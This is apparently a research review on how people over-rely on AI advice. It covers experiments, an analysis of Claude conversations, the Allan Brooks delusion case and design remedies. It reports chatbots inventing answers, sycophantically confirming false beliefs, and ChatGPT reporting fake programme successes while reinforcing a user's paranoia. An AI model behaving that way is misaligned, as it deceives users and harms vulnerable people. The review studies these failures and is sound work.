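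*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. For the pirate ship, it answered a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, when the right answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

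### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies and found rates of 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries appear in search results.

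| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, AI on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, AI on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, AI unrequested | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

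When no money was at stake, accuracy in these three experiments averaged 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. This fall shows that the AI displaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the fifth experiment, people without AI or money at stake got about 38 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 92 for people who saw the AI's answers. Of the 54 extra mistakes, about 34 replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer.

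The AI was slightly more reliable than the paper suggests. Two of the 18 stored replies contain answers that are correct under the researchers' answer key (white for a football team's uniform and green for a turtle). Some of the few right answers in the AI groups may therefore have come from the AI.

In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no AI and no money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of answers they got right. With AI, it was 75.9, although they got only 10% right. When money was at stake, the AI raised confidence from 37.7 to 73.5.

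Money made people more careful, but not enough to protect their earnings. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one paid, so answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. In the fifth experiment, the average participant stood to lose about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. Declining every question would have avoided any loss. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this.

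### When it is reasonable to answer

Whether it is sensible to take advice depends on what a person could know about the adviser at the time. So, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue, people's readiness to answer could have been sensible delegation even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to such assistants had some reason to think that this one would be right too. Confidence of about 76 would be roughly appropriate for an assistant that is right three times in four.

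The experiments therefore don't show how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, or whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right. In that case, though, answering would usually be the better choice.

Still, people could apparently have judged the advice better than they did. When the AI's answers appeared automatically, offering money raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, although the advice was the same. Without AI, money made no difference in that experiment. This suggests that some people accept the AI's answer when no money is at stake but draw on their own doubts or knowledge when a mistake would cost them 10 cents. They may also have looked up the answers elsewhere. The researchers did not record this, but people without AI could have done it too.

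Capraro told IBM Think that people usually combine a human adviser's view with their own, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The experiments had no human adviser for comparison. With answers such as "griffin" and "wolf", participants also could not move partway towards the advice, as they could with a numerical estimate.

### Following an AI on puzzles one could solve

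Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people could work out for themselves, whereas the film questions tested knowledge that most people lacked. The puzzles came from a test where each question has a tempting wrong answer, and finding the right one takes some thought. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

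In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles. About a third of the people worked without AI, and the rest could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the assistant to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. People with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

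By the signal detection formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 0.62, the same as for the programmers who judged assertions. The response bias is much stronger, with a c of about −1.14 compared with −0.33. However, the rates cover only the puzzles where people chose to ask for help, and people who ask are presumably inclined to accept the answer.

The 79.8% also overstates how much harm the AI did, because its wrong answers were mistakes people often make without help. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles where they didn't consult it. If wrong answers affected only the people who asked for them, the overall drop of 14.3 points amounts to about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted the AI. So for every 100 times people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they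 followed it about 80 times, but in about 53 of those they would probably have made a mistake anyway.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents per right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed 92% of the AI's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones, compared with 88% and 80% for people who got neither money nor feedback. Their d′ was about 1.2, roughly four times the other group's, while their general readiness to accept the AI's answers was only slightly lower. As with the film questions, people seem to have been able to check more carefully than they usually did. The experiment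 can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the AI made mistakes.

### What "cognitive surrender" adds

Shaw and Nave explain their results with their Tri-System Theory. It extends a common account in psychology that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They add AI as System 3, a form of cognition that takes place outside the brain. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation.

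Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool but still does the reasoning. An accountant who uses a calculator still decides which figures to add. If she asks a chatbot whether a company can afford a loan and copies its answer, she has handed over the reasoning. Shaw and Nave describe automation bias as a set of specific errors, and surrender as a broader tendency to depend on AI. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person.

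The distinction between surrender and offloading is useful, but the experiments don't measure it directly. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted them as surrendering if they followed its answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the puzzle. By this count, 73.2% of cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. But someone who scrutinises the AI's rationale for a minute and finds it convincing would still count as surrendering. Someone who ignores the AI's answer and solves the puzzle alone would count as offloading, although she has delegated nothing.

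The data don't require a third system either. Accuracy should rise with right advice and fall with wrong advice whenever people give an adviser some weight. An older explanation would be that people use System 1 to accept a confident answer from a familiar source as good enough, and so never engage System 2. Shaw and Nave's own description of surrender includes a brief step through System 1. They argue that if deference depends on how accurate people think the AI is, feedback should weaken it, and they take the deference that remained as a sign of something more. However, feedback did weaken it considerably, and seven puzzles gave people little evidence for revising their opinion of the AI.

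People's own accounts suggest that they can have reasons for deferring to AI. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), an interview and focus group study of software engineering students, one participant did not fully trust AI but said that "it has better knowledge than me". Someone who thinks this has judged AI as a source, even if they no longer judge each answer. The study also describes two students who stopped evaluating the AI's output, got stuck, and then turned to AI even more instead of repairing their own understanding. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they fit Shaw and Nave's idea of growing dependence better than results from seven puzzles in one sitting do.

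### What people can do after wrong explanations

In the studies so far, people answered with the AI's advice in front of them or fresh in their minds. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) also tested people after the AI was taken away. They asked 160 people to classify photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with or without help from GPT-4o, then six more alone. The study focused on cases where the AI names the right style but may explain it wrongly, for instance by saying that an Art Nouveau building has features typical of Art Deco.

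The paper's summary says that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. The figures support a narrower claim. In the final round, each group of 40 people classified this share of buildings correctly:

| Help during the 12 practice buildings | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| AI's classification only | 65% |
| Classification with wrong explanations | 63% |
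| Classification with right explanations | 73% |

People who had read wrong explanations did better than people who had never had AI help. They did worse than people who had read correct explanations, but by only about half a building out of six. Spitzer and colleagues call this difference significant at p = .085, although the usual threshold is .05. People who had read wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's classification.

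There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected what people understood. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. People who had read wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the AI's classifications (p = .046). Those who had read wrong explanations did not score significantly below people who had worked without AI.

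Results on the two tests probably differed because the AI's classifications gave people 12 labelled examples to learn from. Someone can learn to recognise Art Deco from examples and still give the wrong reasons for recognising it. That may not matter until they see an unusual building or have to teach someone else.

AI can also leave people knowing less without teaching them anything false. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for mathematics problems retained less, and interprets this as cognitive surrender. Since AI also reduced the time they spent studying, part of the loss may come from less practice.

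### False headlines and bad logic

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong explanations of news. The 589 participants rated how true statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from GPT-3 and then revised their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. Both labels and explanations could be honest or deceptive.

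A deceptive label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32, so the label alone accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. Deceptive labels also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations lowered it further.

Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest feedback often agreed with what people already thought, which left less to change.

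The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be right. One example headline from Danry and colleagues falsely claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source" would be a valid argument for this headline, although the premise is false. "Vaccine factories use a lot of energy" would be invalid, because it could be true even if the headline were false.

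For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones (p = .02), a difference about as large as the average increase in belief from adding an explanation. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that some people may have noticed the gap in the argument, but weak arguments could also persuade less without anyone working out why. Even a reader who checks the logic perfectly can be misled by a valid argument from a false claim, unless she knows enough about the subject, such as vaccine factories, to recognize that the claim is false.

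This may be why Danry and colleagues found that participants' scores on a short test of resisting tempting answers, the same type as Shaw and Nave's puzzles, made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive explanations. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, by contrast, people who did better on an intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. They could find the mistake by solving the puzzle, whereas careful thought alone seldom reveals whether a news story is true. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI gave deceptive explanations (p = .02), but they may have overestimated what they knew.

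Danry and colleagues measured belief immediately after the feedback, so their experiment can't show whether false beliefs last. The delay in the architecture study was also short, since the whole session took about 15 minutes on average. Lasting effects are plausible, because earlier psychological research that Spitzer and colleagues cite found that misinformation can keep affecting people's reasoning after a correction. To find out whether an AI's wrong explanation does the same, researchers would need to tell some participants that the explanation was wrong, then question all of them again days or weeks after the first session.

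## Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations with AI

Most of the experiments so far can't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They use the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI could lead this person astray in three ways:

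- **Beliefs:** the person comes to think that the land is degraded scrub, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- **Value judgements:** the person knows that the forest matters ecologically, but the conversation pressures them into putting economic needs first, which is not what they really care about.
- **Actions:** the person knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but has little time and asks the AI to write a public comment. The comment doesn't express their position.

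A false belief about the land is an error about what is plausible. The value judgement is closer to a judgement of importance, except that no expert can say how much the forest should matter to this person. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deferring to an AI or losing a skill as harmful in itself. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

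A transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand or did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. The researchers counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written.

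### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as routine technical work, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error was mild, while confirming a delusion or giving fabricated information was severe. Opus also summarised what had happened, and the researchers read descriptions of groups of similar conversations.

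To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on the three risks and on four conditions that might increase them, such as a user's distress. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient measure on a four-level scale, because "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

Fifty conversations are also too few to test how well the model identifies something rare. Only about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations received a severe rating for beliefs. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it assessed, nearly half of the severe ratings would be mistakes. The first filter's errors would instead make the rates too low. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

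The model also couldn't check anything outside the transcript. One example of a severe case in its instructions was a user who suspects their husband of poisoning them, and an AI that calls the concerns alarming and urges the user to leave at once. That reply is reckless if the suspicion is unfounded, but the transcript alone may not show whether it is.

### How often the risks appeared

This table combines rates from the paper with rounded figures from Anthropic's summary of it:

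| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risks varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development, the most common subject, was below 1%.

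In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the more common problems were that Claude agreed too readily with what the user already suspected or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. It rarely invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A user might describe a partner's behaviour and ask whether it was manipulation, and Claude would say it was after hearing only the user's side. Users usually asked for these judgments and seldom disputed them.

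About one in ten of these conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. Some thanked Claude for revealing a supposed conspiracy, and some appeared to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because Claude had confirmed their beliefs. In the cases of distorted action, users had typically sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then said that the message didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

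Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted values. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised the change and told Claude about it in the same conversation. People may not notice for years that their priorities have shifted. The researchers also had no confirmed example of this harm to test their classifier on.

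### Approval and the rise during 2025

Claude users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 of these conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% overall, and did so more often when that potential was moderate or severe.

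Approval ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because people who don't know a belief is false have no reason to complain about it. A company that trains its models on such ratings may therefore reward the models for misleading people.

Part of the higher approval could be due to timing. Overall approval rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over roughly the same period. More of them would come from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers checked that the pattern held within each subject, but they don't report checking it within each month. They also had no ratings of the more cautious replies Claude could have given instead.

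The rise is hard to interpret. It was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. Personal subjects became more common, which explains some of the rise, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have sent feedback about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

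The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that Claude caused the beliefs it confirmed. Someone who already suspects a conspiracy may look for agreement anywhere, and might have got it from a friend or an online forum instead. To measure the AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare people who received agreeable replies with similar people who received sceptical ones. The rates also apply only to one company's users and models in one week, and other chatbots may agree more or less readily.

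### Allan Brooks's discovery

Sharma and colleagues could not follow how a false belief develops over many conversations, but a single case can show this. On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video with his son. He later gave his chat history to *The New York Times*, and DT Next reprinted the newspaper's investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Milton (2026) reconstructed the dates in *Man vs. Machine*.

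Brooks had no history of mental illness and had not finished high school. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". They then developed a theory in which numbers change over time, which ChatGPT named chronoarithmics.

Brooks wanted proof, but he couldn't judge the mathematics or read the programs ChatGPT wrote to test it. The first programs were real, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT reported successes that had not happened. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who looked at the material for the *Times*, said it mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones. Brooks took the reports as evidence, and the theory seemed more plausible to him with each one.

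The theory also came to seem more important. Within two days ChatGPT was describing it as worth patenting. About a week later it claimed that it and Brooks had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments. This gave Brooks a reason to warn people about a possible collapse of digital security, even if he was only half convinced.

On 15 May he contacted the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions, using documents ChatGPT had prepared. He also messaged security experts and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, described himself on LinkedIn as an independent researcher. He was soon spending more than ten hours a day in the chat, eating little and neglecting his job.

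Almost nobody replied. Contacting the experts had given Brooks evidence against his theory, since the obvious explanation for their silence was that they thought it was nonsense. But ChatGPT treated the silence as evidence for the theory, telling him that they hadn't replied because his findings were so serious. On 17 May it added that at least one security agency was probably watching him. He began checking the street through his curtains before he went out.

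In Sharma and colleagues' terms, this was a distorted belief that led to real action. The warnings probably expressed his values, since a conscientious person with the same belief would have sent them, but the time he took from his sons probably did not.

### What broke the belief

Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and the answer was yes every time. These answers gave him no independent evidence, because they came from the same system in the same conversation. His friends were enthusiastic, but they were reading screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. His brother did offer an outside opinion, telling him to snap out of it. Brooks described this to ChatGPT, which replied with reasons to think his brother was mistaken.

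Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. The reply left open whether the theory was viable, but ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically and he was reassured for a while.

By 24 May he had written to dozens of researchers about a supposed message from aliens, and none had answered. He could see why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but found it harder to explain why all the junior researchers would. He opened a new chat with Gemini and asked neutrally how likely it was that someone had made such a discovery. Gemini's answer was close to zero. For half an hour he copied arguments back and forth between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT replied that none of it was real.

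Gemini was not necessarily a better judge than ChatGPT. When the *Times* reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation and asked for the next reply, both continued much as ChatGPT had. The reporters conclude that Gemini had broken the delusion because it received the whole story at once, without the build-up. That seems right, but the earlier exchange with Gemini suggests that the neutral question also mattered. The experts' silence mattered too, because it had made Brooks ready to ask that question.

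It is uncertain how much of this ChatGPT caused. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. His therapist didn't think he had been psychotic. According to Milton, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on more than 200 messages and found unwavering agreement in 86% of those from ChatGPT. This doesn't show what Brooks would have believed if the chatbot had been more sceptical.

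Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging it had released the model, GPT-4o, without adequate safety testing. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 chat logs from people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 users to test newer chatbots, and reports that they still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals. Neither study can show how common the problem is, because both start from people who reported these experiences.

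### Counting reported incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues counted cases of overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from all kinds of AI, not just chatbots. Three language models classified each of 1,339 incidents based on its title and description, and the researchers counted an incident only if all three models classed it as overreliance. They counted 147 incidents, or 11%. The yearly number grew as AI came into wider use.

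One of the researchers also classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The researcher accepted 70% of the incidents the models had counted as overreliance, and the models missed 30% of those the researcher considered overreliance.

These errors don't cancel out, because the database contains far more incidents that the models rejected than incidents they counted. The published figures imply that the researcher would have accepted about 103 of the 147 and added about 208 of the other 1,192, for a total of about 311, more than twice the published count. This estimate is uncertain because the paper says that half the sample came from incidents the models had counted, but its table shows 37%. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

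The database contains only harms that somebody noticed, blamed on an AI and reported, which is a larger problem and one that a better classifier would not solve. For example, if the office manager's program deleted files after a failed copy, she would probably blame the full disk, and no one would report an incident. A rise in the count may reflect more overreliance, more use of AI or more press attention.

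## Ways of reducing overreliance and how well they work

Making an AI's advice less convenient or less convincing will probably lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, simply because they accept fewer answers of any kind. A good remedy must get people to accept fewer wrong answers while accepting at least as many right ones. Researchers have found many ways to achieve the first, but few that clearly achieve both.

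### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are supposed to interrupt quick judgements. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

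When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles also raised the share of people who named the right ingredient for these meals from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%.

Across all the meals, however, accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with the obstacles and 56% without them. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy on those meals by about 5 points, from about 72% to 67%, while raising it by 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong. By the break-even formula for medical explanations, the obstacles would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time.

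Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people like the most effective designs least. Participants found the system more complex with the obstacles, but they did not like or trust it significantly less. Better evidence for the conclusion is that people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The researchers also report that the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. This was true for choosing the best replacement, but the gains in finding the right ingredient were similar, at 21 points for those people and 17 for the others.

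### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously, and often decide that checking isn't worth it.

Suppose a right answer is worth 20 points to someone, a minute of effort costs her 1 point, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If she accepts its answer without checking, she earns 16 points on average. If she checks the explanation, she always notices a wrong answer and then solves the task herself. The table shows what she would earn on average:

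| Task | Accept the answer | Solve it alone | Check the explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 1 minute to solve, 1 minute to check | 16 | 19 | 18.8 |
| Hard: 10 minutes to solve, 8 minutes to check | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard: 10 minutes to solve, 1 minute to check | 16 | 10 | 17 |

The last figure is 20 points, minus 1 for checking, minus 2 because one time in five she must spend 10 minutes solving the task. This is the only row in which the explanation changes her best choice. She would solve the easy task herself with or without an explanation. On the hard task with the slow explanation, checking is faster than solving but still takes too long to be worthwhile, so she accepts the answer without checking it.

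Higher stakes can make even a slow check worthwhile. If a right answer to the hard task were worth 100 points, accepting the AI's answer would earn 80 and the slow check would earn 90. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. At 20 points per answer and 95% accuracy, accepting would earn 19 and the one-minute check only 18.5. As AI systems improve, explanations must therefore become even quicker to check for people to bother checking them.

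Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's explanation highlighted a route, which passed through a wall whenever its suggested exit was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. In later experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when right answers earned more money.

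The account fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that written arguments didn't help, since checking the arguments took about as much effort as answering the law school questions. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a route that crosses no wall proves that the exit is right, and these explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes. A diagnosis or a summary of a contract comes with no such proof, so someone who thinks it worthwhile to check the reasons for a mistaken diagnosis may still find nothing wrong with them.

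### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources also make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults each answer eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. They prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Some replies came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

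| What came with the answer | People agreed with right answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = .002), although the 6-point increase for right answers could be due to chance.

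Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding one raised people's agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.7. With an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, people would do slightly better with sources alone. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone.

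Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and only 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate.

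Many people don't seem to read explanations closely either. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions.

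People read more of the evidence when it is on the same page as the AI's verdict. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They could open two documents beside each verdict without leaving the page. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

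Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of its right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0, compared with 0.57 for the people who read reasoning traces in the exam study. Warren and colleagues attribute this result to the evidence, but every group could open the documents, so the experiment didn't test how people would do without them. Choosing to do more research was also easy, because participants didn't have to carry it out.

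Explanations led people to read less here too. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had a written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change how many right or wrong verdicts people used.

### Expressing doubt

The fact-checking experiment mainly tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately when it explains its uncertainty. One group read ordinary explanations of the verdict. Another read explanations of why the model was more or less certain, with quotations from the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes the work on generating such explanations, which should reflect the model's actual prediction process.

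Explaining the uncertainty had little effect, and the differences between groups were not significant. People who read these explanations used 71.4% of correct verdicts and 32.1% of wrong ones, compared with 76.1% and 39.5% for ordinary explanations and 72.8% and 35.5% for no explanations. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations hard to follow. One explanation, for the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build, gave a headline contradicting the claim as a reason for more certainty. It then gave part of the same headline as a reason for less, because the wording resembled the claim's.

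The certainty score had a clearer effect. People used 62.6% of verdicts when the score was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. But the researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, so the score could not help people decide which verdicts to accept. Stating uncertainty can help people only if the AI is wrong more often when its stated certainty is low.

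*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three simple changes to GPT-4o's advice. The 400 participants answered two law school logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. After answering each question alone, they saw advice and could change their answer. One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice. Another saw highlights on words that the model had assigned a lower probability when generating them. A third saw reasoning that led to an answer without stating it.

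The next table covers the logic questions, and only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer did so without reducing the use of right advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), and the other two changes did not raise it significantly. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

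The result for the disclaimer is encouraging but weak. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, counting different definitions of reliance on the jar estimates, and this was the only significant one, so the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. The disclaimer appeared with all advice, right or wrong, so it could help only by prompting people to think again. The researchers acknowledge that people who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it.

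Highlighting may have failed partly because it marked uncertainty about which word to use, rather than about whether a statement was true. A model can give similar probabilities to two words that mean the same thing, or a high probability to a false statement. Participants knew that highlighted words were "uncertain", but not how the researchers had measured uncertainty. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlighting.

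Participants had little sense of when they had gone wrong. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly (p = .02), and people who feel surer after a mistake are unlikely to go back and check it.

### Leaving out the recommendation

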